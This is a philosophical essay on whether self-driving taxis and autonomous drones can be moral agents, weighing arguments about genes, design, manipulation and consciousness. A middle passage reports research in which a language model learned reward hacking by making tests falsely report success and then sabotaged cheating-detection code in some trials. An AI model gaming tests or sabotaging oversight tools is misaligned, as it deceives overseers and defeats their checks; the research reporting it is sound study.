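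The reply about genes draws on *The Selfish Gene* (1976), in which the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins called living things "survival machines" for their genes. Genes that built bodies good at surviving and reproducing left more copies of themselves. People therefore have drives that helped their ancestors' genes spread, such as hunger, fear and attachment to their children. Dawkins wasn't arguing that machines could be moral agents. Dennett later used his idea in an argument about machines, but that argument was mainly about meaning.

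### A robot that guards a sleeper

Dennett imagines someone who wants to experience the 25th century. The only way to get there is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401, and the capsule needs energy and protection the whole time. Distant descendants may not care to look after it. The sleeper could build a fixed installation in a good location, but someone might later put a freeway there. A safer plan is to put the capsule inside a giant robot that can find its own energy and walk away from danger.

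The sleeper can't steer the robot while unconscious, so the robot has to make its own plans. If other people have the same idea, it will also have to compete with their robots for fuel or form alliances with them. It will set itself secondary goals, some of which may take a century to achieve, and some of which may turn out to be bad for the sleeper. Another robot might even persuade it to abandon its mission.

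Dennett was arguing against philosophers such as Jerry Fodor and John Searle, who held that a machine's states have only derived meaning, which depends on the purposes of its makers and users, whereas human thoughts have a meaning of their own. Keshet draws a similar contrast between the thermometer and the person who thinks there is a dog in the yard. On this view, the sleeper's robot never really plans or decides anything, however sophisticated it becomes, because everything about it derives from the job of protecting the sleeper. Dennett replies that the same would then be true of us, because natural selection designed us to preserve our genes. He accepts that human thoughts also have derived meaning, and thinks they are no worse for it.

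Dennett also describes a vending machine that was built to accept US quarters and is moved to Panama, where it accepts a local coin of the same size and weight. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so whether it makes a mistake in accepting the Panamanian coin depends on what its new owners chose it to detect. Dennett thinks natural selection fixes the meaning of states in animal brains in much the same way, and that where the purpose is unclear, there may be no further fact about what a state means.

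In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalled his surprise that philosophers had dismissed the survival-machine idea as too radical, since the biology behind it wasn't controversial. Natural selection explains why people have the brains they do, but it doesn't follow that what a person is trying to do at a given moment is really a goal of her genes.

Sullins reports that in an essay about HAL, the computer in *2001*, Dennett argued that a machine could in principle be a murderer. To be culpable, it would need beliefs about its beliefs and desires about its desires, and Dennett didn't think any machine of the time had these.

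### What the reply proves

If adult humans are moral agents, the genetics reply refutes premise 2 by showing that a moral agent can get its goals from outside. It doesn't prove that any machine is a moral agent, since a self-driving taxi could still fail to be one for another reason. Sullins can accept this, because he goes on to set conditions that a robot must meet.

He also concludes that robust free will must be a "red herring" in debates about moral agency, since humans may not have it either. That follows only if we can assume that humans are moral agents. Someone who is sure that moral agency requires robust free will could conclude instead that there may be no moral agents at all.

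The philosopher Galen Strawson argues that nobody is ultimately responsible for anything. He reasons that people do what they do because of the way they are, so to be ultimately responsible for their actions, they would have to be ultimately responsible for the way they are, at least mentally. They would have to have chosen to be that way, which they could only have done on the basis of values and preferences they already had. They would then have to be responsible for those values and preferences too, and so on in an endless series that nobody can complete.

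For example, a driver who nearly hits a cyclist may resolve to become more patient, and succeed. She has changed herself, but because she already cared about other people's safety, and she didn't create that concern from nothing. Adding chance to this process wouldn't help her any more than it helped PERI.

Strawson's conclusion is about a responsibility so strong that it would make it fair to reward people with heaven or punish them with hell. It leaves open whether an act was wrong. The undemanding criteria don't require fitness for blame, so his argument doesn't affect whether humans or machines meet them. On the standard account, which ties moral agency to blame, it could rule out both humans and taxis. Many philosophers respond that ordinary responsibility doesn't require people to have made themselves. They think it is enough that a person can now understand reasons and act on them,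 wherever that ability came from. If they are right, the taxi's responsibility depends on whether it has the same ability.

Bryson (2016), in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, accepts the starting point of the genetics reply, tracing every human value to our evolutionary origins as apes, but still opposes assigning responsibility to machines. She argues that people have "perfect control over when and how a robot is created", so they would be disowning their own design if they held the robot responsible for carrying it out. She thinks societies decide the moral status of robots, partly by choosing what to build. The genetics reply doesn't answer her objection, because she doesn't claim that an agent whose goals come from outside is incapable of moral action. Her definition of a moral action requires only that an agent have more than one option, that its society prefer one of them, and that the agent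 be able to recognize which one and act accordingly. She thinks engineers can build machines that do this.

### Aims that depart from their source

A closer comparison between genes and programming might show whether a taxi lacks something that humans have. Simon points out the most obvious difference, which is that programmers decide what a robot will do, while parents don't choose their child's genes. Whether it matters that someone intended the result is a separate question from whether the goals came from outside. Simon also cites twin research in which the identical twin of a person with depression had about a 50% chance of being depressed, compared with about 25% for a fraternal twin. If anything, this supports the genetics reply, because it suggests that genes shape people's minds.

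A more interesting difference is how far people and cars can depart from the source of their goals. Natural selection favored people who wanted sex, and for most of human history sex tended to lead to children. With contraception, people can satisfy the desire while preventing the outcome that explains why they have it. Dawkins describes this as a small rebellion against the genes. A car's planner seems incapable of anything similar. As in the cyclist example, it scores each path by the measure its engineers gave it and has no other basis for choosing among them.

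That fairly describes a planner with a formula that someone wrote down. In a trained system, engineers choose the rewards and the examples, but the system may learn to pursue something else that coincided with reward during training. Researchers showed this in 2022 with a simple video game in which reaching a coin earned the reward. During training, they always placed the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they later moved the coin, the software often ran past it to the end.

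Newer systems can depart from their training in less predictable ways. In November 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic described a language model they had taught about cheating on programming tasks, such as by making the tests report success even when the program didn't work. They then trained it on tasks where cheating earned a reward, and it learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in ways they had never rewarded. When they asked it to help write code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in about 12% of trials.

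The driving model ORION shows a hint of something similar. It slowed down when researchers repeatedly fed it the word "depicts", so it had evidently learned a response that its developers didn't intend. This looks more like a quirk than a goal, though, and it doesn't show that any taxi on the road is pursuing its own goals.

These results weaken the contrast with contraception. They also suggest that Bryson overstates how much control people have over *how* they create a robot, although she says that unexpected behavior doesn't reduce the designers' responsibility. But a system can pursue something its makers didn't intend without governing itself. A moth that circles a porch light isn't doing what natural selection favored, but it isn't rebelling either. People who use contraception usually know what it prevents and have a reason to prevent it, whereas the software that ran past the coin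 had only learned to go right.

### Can a machine question its own goal?

People sometimes give up aims that have organized their lives, as when someone who has devoted years to a political cause decides to devote herself to her family instead. The philosopher Wolfgang Totschnig asks whether an AI could change its aims in a similar way. Many writers on the future of AI think it couldn't, based on what he calls the finality argument. According to this argument, a rational agent judges every action by its final goal, the one that its other goals serve. Changing that goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it, so by its own standard the agent always has a reason not to. For example, an AI whose final goal was to make as many paper clips as possible would make fewer if it took up another goal.

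Defenders of this argument say that human changes of heart don't refute it, because most people never had a final goal, only a mixture of instincts and social influences, different ones of which are strongest at different times. Totschnig grants that this is probably true in some cases, but he has two arguments against the general claim.

He first argues that an agent has to interpret its goal, and that its interpretation depends on what it believes about the world. Suppose the paper-clip AI is about to turn all the world's paper, and everyone who might use it, into paper clips. It would have to decide whether a piece of bent wire is still a paper clip when there is no paper left to hold together and nobody left to use it. Defining a paper clip in technical terms wouldn't fully solve the problem, because technical terms rest on scientific theories that can turn out to be wrong. An AI with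 the goal of serving humanity would have far more to interpret, and its actions might be nothing like what its makers had in mind, even if the wording of the goal never changed.

This is only partly convincing, because an agent that reinterprets an instruction may still be trying to follow it, as a judge does when she applies an old law to a new technology. The person who left her political cause went further and gave up the goal itself.

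Totschnig therefore also argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has force only if some value supports it, and would drop any goal it found unsupported. This argument is more doubtful, because an anthropologist can understand a taboo without feeling bound by it, and an AI might likewise understand that people expect goals to have a justification without caring whether its own goal has one. Totschnig considers the argument decisive, but it assumes that an agent who understands reasons will also be motivated by them, and philosophers have long disagreed about that.

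He is arguing about what is possible in principle. His example of a machine that can't change its goal is a self-driving car. Engineers could have programmed it to knock over stop signs instead of driving safely, and because it can't learn about anything outside road traffic, it could never discover a reason to prefer one of these goals to the other.

In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) trace this limit to the way engineers usually design AI, in which people specify an objective and the machine looks for efficient ways to achieve it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that machines instead try to find out what people want, while remaining uncertain about it. Wright and Sparks think this is an improvement but doesn't go far enough, because people sometimes want things that aren't good. They want machines to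 reason about which ends are worth pursuing, though they say machines may never have the freedom that Kant's idea of autonomy requires.

The ability to revise aims may also come in degrees. Wheeler describes a scale of autonomy proposed by Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science. On this scale, an agent's autonomy increases with how much its own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behavior, how much those mechanisms arise from within it rather than from an external design, and how much it can reflect on and change them.

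A Waymo taxi does worse than a ten-year-old on every part of this scale. It gets some credit because its driving comes from training instead of engineers writing out every rule, but it doesn't have much of a history of its own. Two taxis with the same software would presumably handle the same junction alike, even if one had spent the year in San Francisco and the other in Phoenix. A taxi also can't examine its own network and decide to change it.

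The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that learning could give a machine's states a meaning that its designers hadn't assigned. Fodor objected that Dretske needed a sharp line between learning and use, and that any such line would be arbitrary. Unlike a child, a self-driving taxi has such a line at each software release.

### A whole life and a stretch of road

Human aims also cover much more than a car's. Wheeler thinks a fully autonomous agent needs to be able to arrive at a plan for its life and adapt it as evidence and experience accumulate, an ability that Boden's scale leaves out. The range of human aims matters because people can use one concern to criticize another. Suppose a passenger tells a human taxi driver that he is on his way to beat up his former girlfriend. The driver wants the fare, but she also cares about what happens to the woman, so she may refuse to take him or call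 the police. A self-driving taxi weighs a journey's speed against its comfort and risk, but its driving software has no goal outside traffic that could count against making the journey at all.

This is a limitation of current taxis and may not apply to machines in general. A language model can discuss the passenger's plan and why it is wrong.

The skeptic can use these differences to replace premise 2 with the more defensible claim that an agent must be able to question its aims to be a moral agent. This excludes the taxi and every weapon discussed so far, but not adult humans, wherever their aims came from. It also excludes very young children, which fits the usual view that they are only partly moral agents. Floridi, Sanders and Sullins can still reject the new premise, because their criteria don't require self-government. But they would have to argue directly that moral agency doesn't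 require it, since the genetics reply doesn't help them.

### Who set the goal, and who controls the machine now

People who object that humans set a machine's goals often mean both that the goals came from outside and that outsiders are still in control. Riders give a self-driving taxi its destinations, remote staff advise it, and the company updates its software. Commanders give weapons their orders, which is part of why Nyholm sees such machines as partners in a collaboration with people. The reply that genes set human goals addresses only where the goals came from, because a person doesn't get new instructions from her genes each time her situation changes.

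Dawkins compared genes to the programmer of a chess computer, who prepares the program in advance and then has to let it play on its own. Genes work by directing the production of proteins, which is much too slow for responding to a predator. They affect behavior mostly by building a brain beforehand, and the brain makes the decisions. He illustrated the point with *A for Andromeda*, a science-fiction story about aliens 200 light-years away. They are too far away to hold a conversation with Earth, so they transmit instructions for building a computer that can act for them there. Dennett's sleeper solves the same problem in the same way.

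Genes keep affecting people throughout life, as when puberty changes what they want. But nobody sets off puberty in response to what a teenager is doing at that moment, whereas a remote assistant can direct a taxi to the curb in response to what has just happened in the street.

Bringsjord's views also show why the two complaints need separating. RPI quotes him, on his team's work on moral reasoning for robots, as saying that the main purpose of building autonomous robots is that "you don't have to tell them what to do." This is compatible with his argument about PERI, because a robot can work without instructions even though people supplied everything it reasons with. Bringsjord can therefore grant it operational autonomy and still deny that it has a will of its own.

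Sullins, by contrast, considers only present control when judging whether a robot is autonomous, so the origin of its goals doesn't matter to him.

His appeal to socialization also covers present control, which an appeal to genes can't, because parents, employers and police officers give people new instructions while they are acting. A human taxi driver goes where her riders tell her and takes calls from a dispatcher, but she still does wrong if she carelessly runs someone over. So present control, at least in the form of instructions, doesn't rule out moral agency either.

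Whether control undermines autonomy seems to depend on how the control works. The driver hears the instruction, weighs it against other things and can refuse. Wheeler, following Dennett, notes that we can sometimes control a self-controlling agent through its circumstances without undermining its autonomy. A city that closes a street changes where the driver goes without changing her judgment. It would be quite different if her employer could alter her brain overnight to change how much she cared about cyclists.

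A destination given to a self-driving taxi is like an instruction to a driver, because the software still has to work out how to act on it. Advice from remote staff may be similar if they supply a fact rather than choose the maneuver. A software update is more like the operation on the driver's brain, because it can replace the part of the system that weighs options. The complaint about present control is therefore fairly weak for destinations but much stronger for updates.

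### The taxi, and a weapon out of contact

When the Waymo taxi in Santa Monica braked, nobody outside it was directing it, and nobody could have stepped in quickly enough. The company had set the goal of avoiding pedestrians, but genes set our goals too, so having goals set from outside isn't enough to disqualify an agent. Neither outside control nor outside goals, then, gives a good reason to deny that the braking was the taxi's own act. The drive to the curb afterward is different, because a remote assistant directed it.

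The taxi looks less independent when viewed over months. Waymo can change how all its cars behave around pedestrians, and the cars cannot reject the change. Anyone who judges the taxi's *character*, meaning how it tends to act across many trips, is judging something the company can rewrite.

Losing contact with its pilot surely doesn't make a drone a moral agent. Jamming the drone's radio takes control away from the pilot without adding anything to the drone, and a thrown stone is also beyond anyone's control. If present control were all that mattered, the jammed drone would have a better claim to moral agency than a taxi that can contact remote staff at any time.

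The drone is a poor candidate for moral agency partly because its pilot had already chosen the truck, leaving the drone only to steer. Genes never determine an act so specifically. They may give someone a taste for sugar, but not the decision to steal from a particular bakery. It therefore seems worth asking how much of a particular act outsiders had decided before it began, as well as where the goals came from and who is in control.

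| Case | Can outsiders redirect it during the act? | What outsiders had settled beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Human taxi driver on a job | Yes, by telling her, but she can refuse | The destination |
| Taxi braking in Santa Monica | Not in the time available | That it should avoid pedestrians, but not what to do about this one |
| Drone that has lost its link | No | The exact target |
| Radar-seeking loitering munition | Often not | The area and the kinds of radar, but not the transmitter |
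| Zaporizhzhia drone, on the Ukrainian account | Not publicly known | The gas station and the types of target, but not the exact one |

The taxi had more left to work out than any of the weapons, and the drone that lost its link had the least. The Zaporizhzhia drone falls in between, although it could choose only what to hit within a single gas station. A soldier ordered to destroy that gas station would have had no more say over the location, but she could have seen people filling up their cars and refused. The published accounts of the drone's software describe nothing that would have given it a reason to refuse.

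## Does deliberate design rule out moral agency?

The genetics reply shows that a moral agent's goals can come from outside it, but someone who accepts this can still think that a deliberate designer makes a difference. Waymo's engineers had a purpose in training taxis to avoid pedestrians, while evolution had none in giving people a fear of heights or an attachment to their children.

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), the University of Helsinki philosophers Hakli and Mäkelä compare robots to people whom others have manipulated. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they conclude that robots can't have the kind of autonomy that moral responsibility requires, because they are products of engineering.

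Skeptics usually name some capacity that robots lack, and roboticists reply that they will build it into the next generation. So Hakli and Mäkelä grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers will one day build robots with consciousness, emotions and the ability to adopt whatever values the robots find best supported by reasons. They argue that even these robots might not be responsible, because responsibility also depends on how an agent came to have its capacities.

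Their argument is about responsibility, so it applies to the stricter senses of moral agency. Floridi could accept it and still call some machines moral agents, because he distinguishes being the source of a harm from being to blame for it.

### Beth's new values

Hakli and Mäkelä rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who tells a story about two colleagues. Ann works on philosophy twelve hours a day, every day, and enjoys almost all of it. Beth is just as talented, but after years of reflection she values many other things more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, then brainwashers who secretly give Beth the same values and erase any competing ones. Beth now loves long days in the office and approves of her new way of life when she thinks critically about it.

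The two women are now alike in every relevant way, but Mele thinks that only Ann is autonomous. If he is right, autonomy depends on an agent's history as well as its present state of mind.

A new robot has no earlier values for anyone to erase, so it isn't quite like Beth. Mele also imagines a devil who creates an agent with certain values already in place. He calls such values *compelled* if the agent can't get rid of them, or even weaken them much, and didn't arrange to have them. Hakli and Mäkelä apply this to robots:

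1. A robot needs some goal that engineers gave it, such as a reward to maximize, or it would do nothing at all.
2. The robot can't get rid of that goal and didn't arrange to have it, so the goal is compelled.
3. An agent isn't responsible for actions that stem from a compelled goal.
4. Therefore, a robot isn't responsible for actions that stem from the goal its engineers gave it.

They say that learning doesn't make a robot a moral agent, because its original goal directs what it learns. They contrast robots with a soldier's son who takes on his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing, he grows uncomfortable, goes through a crisis, gives up nearly all his beliefs and becomes a peace activist.

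Premise 3 is the doubtful step. A baby wants to avoid pain and stay close to the people who look after her. She can't get rid of these desires, she didn't arrange to have them, and they direct much of what she learns. Hakli and Mäkelä reply to such comparisons that the way outside factors shape an agent is what matters, and that robots are shaped in a way closer to manipulation. But they also agree with Mele that compulsion doesn't require an agent to do the compelling. That makes it hard to see why evolution can't compel a baby's desires as engineers compel a robot's goals.

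The mercenary example doesn't settle the matter either. He probably didn't choose his discomfort with killing, but he can use some of his values to reject others. A robot that adopted the values best supported by reasons would seem able to do that too, and Hakli and Mäkelä grant that engineers might build one.

### Professor Plum

The philosopher Derk Pereboom made the best-known argument about manipulation, which challenges human responsibility. It concerns *determinism*, the view that the past and the laws of nature allow only one possible future. *Compatibilists* think people could be free and responsible even if determinism were true.

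In *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, De Marco and Cyr (2024) set out Pereboom's four cases. In each, Professor Plum decides to kill White for selfish reasons, and something beyond his control determines that decision.

In Case 1, neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by remote control. Just before he starts thinking about what to do, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic. They know this will lead him to kill White, and he wouldn't have done it otherwise.

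In Case 2, the neuroscientists program Plum in advance to reason in a way that later leads him to the same decision.

In Case 3, nobody tampers with his brain. He grows up in an egoistic society that instills the same tendencies in him.

In Case 4, Plum lives in an ordinary deterministic world. He has the same tendencies and makes the same decision, but no one manipulates him.

Plum meets the usual compatibilist conditions for responsibility. His decision comes from a process that responds to reasons, for instance, and he endorses the desires he acts on. Pereboom argues as follows:

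1. Plum isn't responsible in Case 1.
2. No difference between any case and the next affects whether he is responsible.
3. Therefore, he isn't responsible in Case 4, and nobody in a deterministic world is responsible for anything.

Some compatibilists reject premise 2. For example, *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, published in the philosophy journal *Ergo* in 2025, argues that Case 1 is different because pressing the button interferes with Plum's ability to act intentionally at all, which growing up in a selfish society doesn't do.

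Michael McKenna instead uses premise 2 against premise 1. He starts with Case 4, where an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible, so she should be unsure whether he is. If the differences between the cases don't matter, she should also be unsure about Case 1.

A drone under a pilot's continuous control is rather like Plum in Case 1, and one that runs on prewritten software is more like Plum in Case 2. But Pereboom's argument is of little use for excluding only machines from moral agency, because it works only if there is no relevant difference between engineering and ordinary human development. Hakli and Mäkelä's position requires such a difference.

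### The goddess and the zygote

Mele's other case is closer to how engineers make machines. The goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in 30 years. She knows the exact state of her deterministic universe and all its laws. She creates a zygote, the single cell from which a person develops, in a woman, knowing that it will grow into a man called Ernie whose action will cause the event. She doesn't need to interfere in his life after that.

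The argument has the same form as Pereboom's, with only one step between the designed agent and everyone else:

1. Ernie isn't responsible for the act.
2. The way Ernie's zygote came about makes no relevant difference between him and an ordinary person in a deterministic world.
3. Therefore, ordinary people in a deterministic world aren't responsible for what they do.

Premise 1 is hard to defend, though many people accept it when they first hear the story. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* compares Ernie with Bernie, who is exactly like him except that his zygote formed in the ordinary way. The two men could have the same thoughts for 30 years and weigh the same reasons before they act. One can say that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to decide what to value, but Ernie had no such ability for Diana to bypass.

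Like Diana, engineers work before the agent exists, but they know much less than she does. Waymo's engineers were more like a Diana who wants her creation to be careful in general, since nobody at the company planned for a taxi to brake for a particular girl in Santa Monica on January 23. The people behind the Zaporizhzhia drone came somewhat closer to planning a specific act, because according to the Ukrainian account they chose the gas station and the kinds of thing to hit there.

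### Does it matter that someone intended the result?

We can test whether a designer's intentions matter by considering a case with no designer. Natalie is one of the kindest people on earth until an electromagnetic storm passes over her house and changes her values while she sleeps. The next day she plans her neighbor's murder and carries it out. People who think Beth isn't responsible for her new way of life will probably excuse Natalie too, even though nobody intended the change in her values. If they do, the wrong done by a manipulator can't be what excuses Beth.

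Some philosophers still think that a manipulator's involvement affects whether the victim is morally responsible, and *Manipulation cases in free will and moral responsibility, part 2* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) describes several versions of this view. Gideon Yaffe points out that a manipulator typically watches the victim and is ready to step in if the victim strays from the plan, which leaves fewer ways the victim's life could go. Waymo similarly retrains its models after they drive poorly. But it does so between trips, so Yaffe's point counts more against the taxi's responsibility for its character than against its responsibility for a single maneuver.

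Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias look for the *causal source* of an act by comparing how reliably and how stably different decisions are connected to the outcome. The connection is *reliable* if changes in the decision predict changes in the outcome, as an expert shooter's choice of target predicts where the bullet goes. It is *stable* if it would hold even if the circumstances changed. They argue that Diana's decision has a stronger connection to Ernie's act than his own decision does, so he isn't fully responsible. They accept that Natalie is responsible, since no one else's decision led to hers.

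This theory seems to imply that neither the taxi nor Waymo is the source of the taxi's braking. The car's planning predicts when and how hard it brakes much better than anything its engineers decided, so it is more reliably connected to the braking. But if the software had performed badly around schools, Waymo would probably have retrained it until it braked, so the company's decision may be more stably connected. Hannah Tierney and David Glick raised the same difficulty with a mafia boss who hires an assassin. The assassin decides to use poison on Thursday evening, but if he failed, the boss could hire someone else. Neither decision has the stronger connection on both measures, so the theory seems to imply that neither man is the source of the murder. Since both men are plainly responsible, the theory probably needs revision before it is used to divide responsibility between a company and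 its car.

### Four replies

One response is to accept that the designed agent is responsible. Harry Frankfurt held that how freely someone acts on her desires depends on her state of mind around the time she acts, not on where the desires came from. On this view, Beth is responsible for how she lives now, and Plum is a murderer even in Case 1. To make this easier to believe, defenders point out that new parents and religious converts can undergo sudden changes in values that they don't control, yet we still hold them responsible for what they do afterward. John Fischer suggests that people who hear these stories notice the victim's lack of autonomy and mistake it for a lack of responsibility.

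In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) judge an agent only by its desires and how they explain its conduct. They imagine Tesber, a self-driving taxi whose sole aim on the road is profit. At night, in a narrow lane, it detects a man lying in its path. Stopping would take time, and nobody would find out if it kept going, so it runs him over. They argue that Tesber is blameworthy in the sense that we can fairly disapprove of its indifference to the man's life, just as we would disapprove of a human driver who did this for the same reason. They don't claim that it deserves punishment.

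On one theory of desire, wanting something for its own sake means having a learning system that treats it as a reward. The built-in reward that Hakli and Mäkelä regard as compelled would then give the machine desires of its own. Design also strengthens the case against Tesber. Altehenger and colleagues say that the lack of a desire explains an act only if the agent could easily have had that desire. Tesber's designers could easily have given it a desire to avoid killing people, whereas a dog couldn't easily have had one.

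Waymo's taxis are weaker candidates for moral agency than Tesber. Their software receives rewards during training but doesn't learn from rewards on the road, so on the reward theory the taxis may no longer have desires. They might have desires on a simpler theory that Altehenger and colleagues also consider, in which a desire for something is just a tendency to do whatever seems likely to bring it about. Altehenger and colleagues also claim that a drone built only to kill would show ill will, but that drone, like Tesber, is imaginary.

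Another reply requires an agent's values to have a suitable history. On this view, Beth's values would have been her own if she had come to them by thinking, and the brainwashers prevented that. This explains the difference between Beth and Ann well, but Ernie is a harder case because his adult values developed in the normal way. Someone who objects only to bypassing an agent's own thinking has to say that Ernie is responsible. A designer could then meet the requirement by building an agent that starts with simple aims and develops its later values through its own reflection. Hakli and Mäkelä's stricter version also rules out inborn aims that the agent can't shed, which makes it hard for a human being to meet.

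One reply, which Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), requires the agent to make its values its own. They hold that a person is responsible for an action if the process behind it is her own and responds to reasons, including moral ones. She makes the process her own by *taking responsibility* for it, which means seeing that her choices affect the world, accepting that other people can fairly praise or blame her for them, and basing this view of herself on evidence. Children usually come to take responsibility as their parents respond to what they do.

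The person must actually have come to see herself in this way, so the requirement concerns her history. Fischer and Ravizza don't think a scientist could meet it for her by implanting the finished belief, since the belief wouldn't rest on her evidence in the right way. But Ernie can take responsibility as he grows up, like anyone else, and Fischer accepts that he is responsible despite Diana's plans. Pereboom doubts that ownership distinguishes his cases, because Plum seems to own his reasoning about as much in Case 1 as in Case 2.

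Pereboom himself concludes that no one is responsible. As *Precis of Derk Perebooms Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* explains, he thinks people could have the necessary control if they were a special kind of cause outside the usual chain of events, but that this conflicts with our best physics. He adds that life without free will would still have meaning and morality, and might even be better. On this view, neither the taxi nor a human driver is responsible for hitting anyone, so the taxi's having a designer makes no difference.

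### Training, upbringing and breeding

In all these cases, someone knows fairly precisely what the agent will do. Engineers who train a driving network choose its examples and rewards, but they don't choose what it will do in each situation.

Training resembles manipulation in that it changes the network directly, without giving it reasons or a chance to refuse. Initial training is more like what Diana did than what the brainwashers did, since there is nothing yet to override. Retraining a working system is closer to what happened to Beth, except that Beth had thought about her old values and wanted to keep them, while a taxi doesn't evaluate its old software.

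De Marco and Cyr's examples suggest that training can be manipulation even though engineers often don't foresee the results. They imagine a beginner at brain surgery who tries to turn a kind woman into a killer and succeeds by luck, though he fails with his other patients. The woman seems no more responsible for the murder she then commits than she would be if he had been an expert. If so, engineers' failure to predict a network's behavior doesn't make the network responsible for it.

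Sullins made the more flattering comparison, to upbringing, when he likened programmers to parents. Parents also rely on examples and rewards, and hope that their child will behave well in situations they never discussed. But the child can ask why a rule exists, decide that the answer is bad and, like the mercenary, give up what she learned at home. The training of today's driving networks resembles only the earliest stage of upbringing, before a child can question anything. Pereboom's Case 3 shows that even human upbringing can look like manipulation if it leaves no room for such questions.

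Breeding falls between the two. A sheepdog breeder chooses which animals reproduce, which shapes how their descendants behave, but doesn't decide what any dog will do about a particular sheep. Car companies similarly test versions of their software, keep those that drive well and put them in every car. But training usually adjusts one network step by step, which is more like rewarding a single dog for good behavior. *Probing Networked Agency* (Balogh, 2019) challenges Sullins's comparison of robots with dogs as part of an argument against placing moral responsibility in robots. One weakness of the comparison is that a sheepdog keeps learning after it leaves the breeder.

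Breeding is still the best analogy for how much the makers decide in advance. Nobody thinks a sheepdog's herding is the breeder's action, so deliberately shaping an agent's dispositions doesn't seem to make its acts someone else's. But Waymo can rewrite the dispositions of cars already on the road, which a breeder can't do with working dogs, and in that respect training is still closer to manipulation.

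### What a designer would have to build

In *Designing responsible agents*, the philosopher Zacharus Gudmunsen (2025) answers Hakli and Mäkelä directly. He calls stories like Ernie's *design cases* and argues that a designed agent can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility. He says that each reply to the design cases allows for a responsible designed agent, but that some replies constrain the designer much more severely than others.

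Gudmunsen had earlier been less optimistic. In *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), he argued that designed systems generally can't be responsible because they aren't autonomous, though some kinds of design might avoid the problem. He thought it more promising to let artificial agents evolve, so that they would develop values no designer had chosen for them. If Hakli and Mäkelä are right that compulsion doesn't require an agent who compels, evolution alone wouldn't be enough, because an evolved agent might also be unable to shed the values it began with.

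Pereboom's skepticism is hard to reconcile with Gudmunsen's claim, because a designer can't build a responsible agent if nobody is responsible. On both views, though, design isn't what rules responsibility out. Each of the other positions implies a requirement that a designer would have to meet, and the table shows whether today's machines meet it.

| Position | What the designer would have to build | Waymo taxi | Zaporizhzhia drone, on the Ukrainian account |
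|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: only the present state of mind counts | An agent that endorses the desires it acts on | Fails; nothing suggests that it has attitudes toward its own aims | Fails |
| The manipulator matters | An agent whose particular acts nobody planned or steers | Largely passes for a single maneuver; doubtful over months of updates | Doubtful; people chose the place and the types of target |
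| Suitable history | An agent that forms its later values by its own reflection; on the strict version, one that can also shed its first ones | Fails; only the company revises its aims | Fails |
| Fischer and Ravizza: ownership | An agent that responds to moral reasons and learns to see itself as fairly open to praise and blame | Fails; it responds to traffic but has no such view of itself | Fails |
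| Pereboom: no one is responsible | Nothing would be enough | Not responsible, like everyone else | Not responsible, like everyone else |

The manipulator's plans matter in only one of these positions, and the taxi does better on that one than on the others. It fails the requirements of Frankfurt, the history theorists, and Fischer and Ravizza because it lacks certain abilities, and those theories don't imply that a designed machine could never have them. If a storm had assembled the same car with the same software by chance, the car would fail those requirements too.

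## Stricter criteria: consciousness, moral reasons and answering for one's acts

Philosophers who think today's machines lack an ability required for moral agency disagree about which ability matters most. Some say it is consciousness. Others say it is the ability to act for moral reasons, to assess one's own desires, or to answer to other people.

### Pride, shame and accountability

The philosopher Kenneth Himma holds that a moral agent is something accountable for its behavior, and that accountability requires two capacities. First, the agent must choose its acts freely, which means at least that it causes them directly. A man doesn't meet this condition if someone has drugged him into an irresistible rage. Second, the agent must know right from wrong. It must have concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasp basic moral principles, recognize the facts that make a principle relevant,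 and be able to apply the principle in clear cases, such as setting fire to a person.

Neither capacity mentions consciousness, but Himma thinks both presuppose it. His argument from accountability runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral agent is accountable for what it does.
2. If something is accountable, then praise, blame, reward or punishment can be a rational response to it.
3. These responses are rational only toward something that can feel states such as pride and shame.
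4. Therefore, a moral agent must be conscious.

Nobody has good evidence that a self-driving taxi or an autonomous drone feels anything, so if moral agency requires the ability to feel, we have no grounds for calling either one a moral agent.

Premise 3 is open to doubt, because blame also changes what people do next. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* points out that a military robot able to tell combatants from civilians would sometimes make mistakes, so its makers would want it to respond appropriately when people blamed it. Guilt could then be a kind of error correction, which a robot might have without feeling anything. Today's machines lack even this, since a taxi's software doesn't treat a pedestrian's anger as a reason to drive differently, and a drone that has exploded can't correct its mistakes. Error correction may not amount to guilt anyway, since a spell checker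 that learns a new word corrects an error without accepting blame for it.

### Moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, gives a fuller account of why feeling matters. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves the same way but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, betray its friends and apologize as people do, but without any guilt or sympathy. Véliz argues that it wouldn't be a moral agent. She thinks algorithms are limited moral zombies, since they duplicate only some of what people do.

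She argues that nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without knowing what pain is like. One needn't have felt every kind of pain, since people who have never given birth can sympathize with a woman in labor. But something that feels nothing can't value anything, and what engineers call its values are only items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. S, the weight on collisions in the cyclist example, fits that description.

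Véliz applies this to both machines. A self-driving car can't refuse to drive its owner to work because it wants to see the countryside, and a killer robot can't become a pacifist after thinking about what it has done. These examples show that the machines don't govern themselves, but they show less about feeling. A cat has feelings and ignores its owner on a whim, but it isn't a moral agent.

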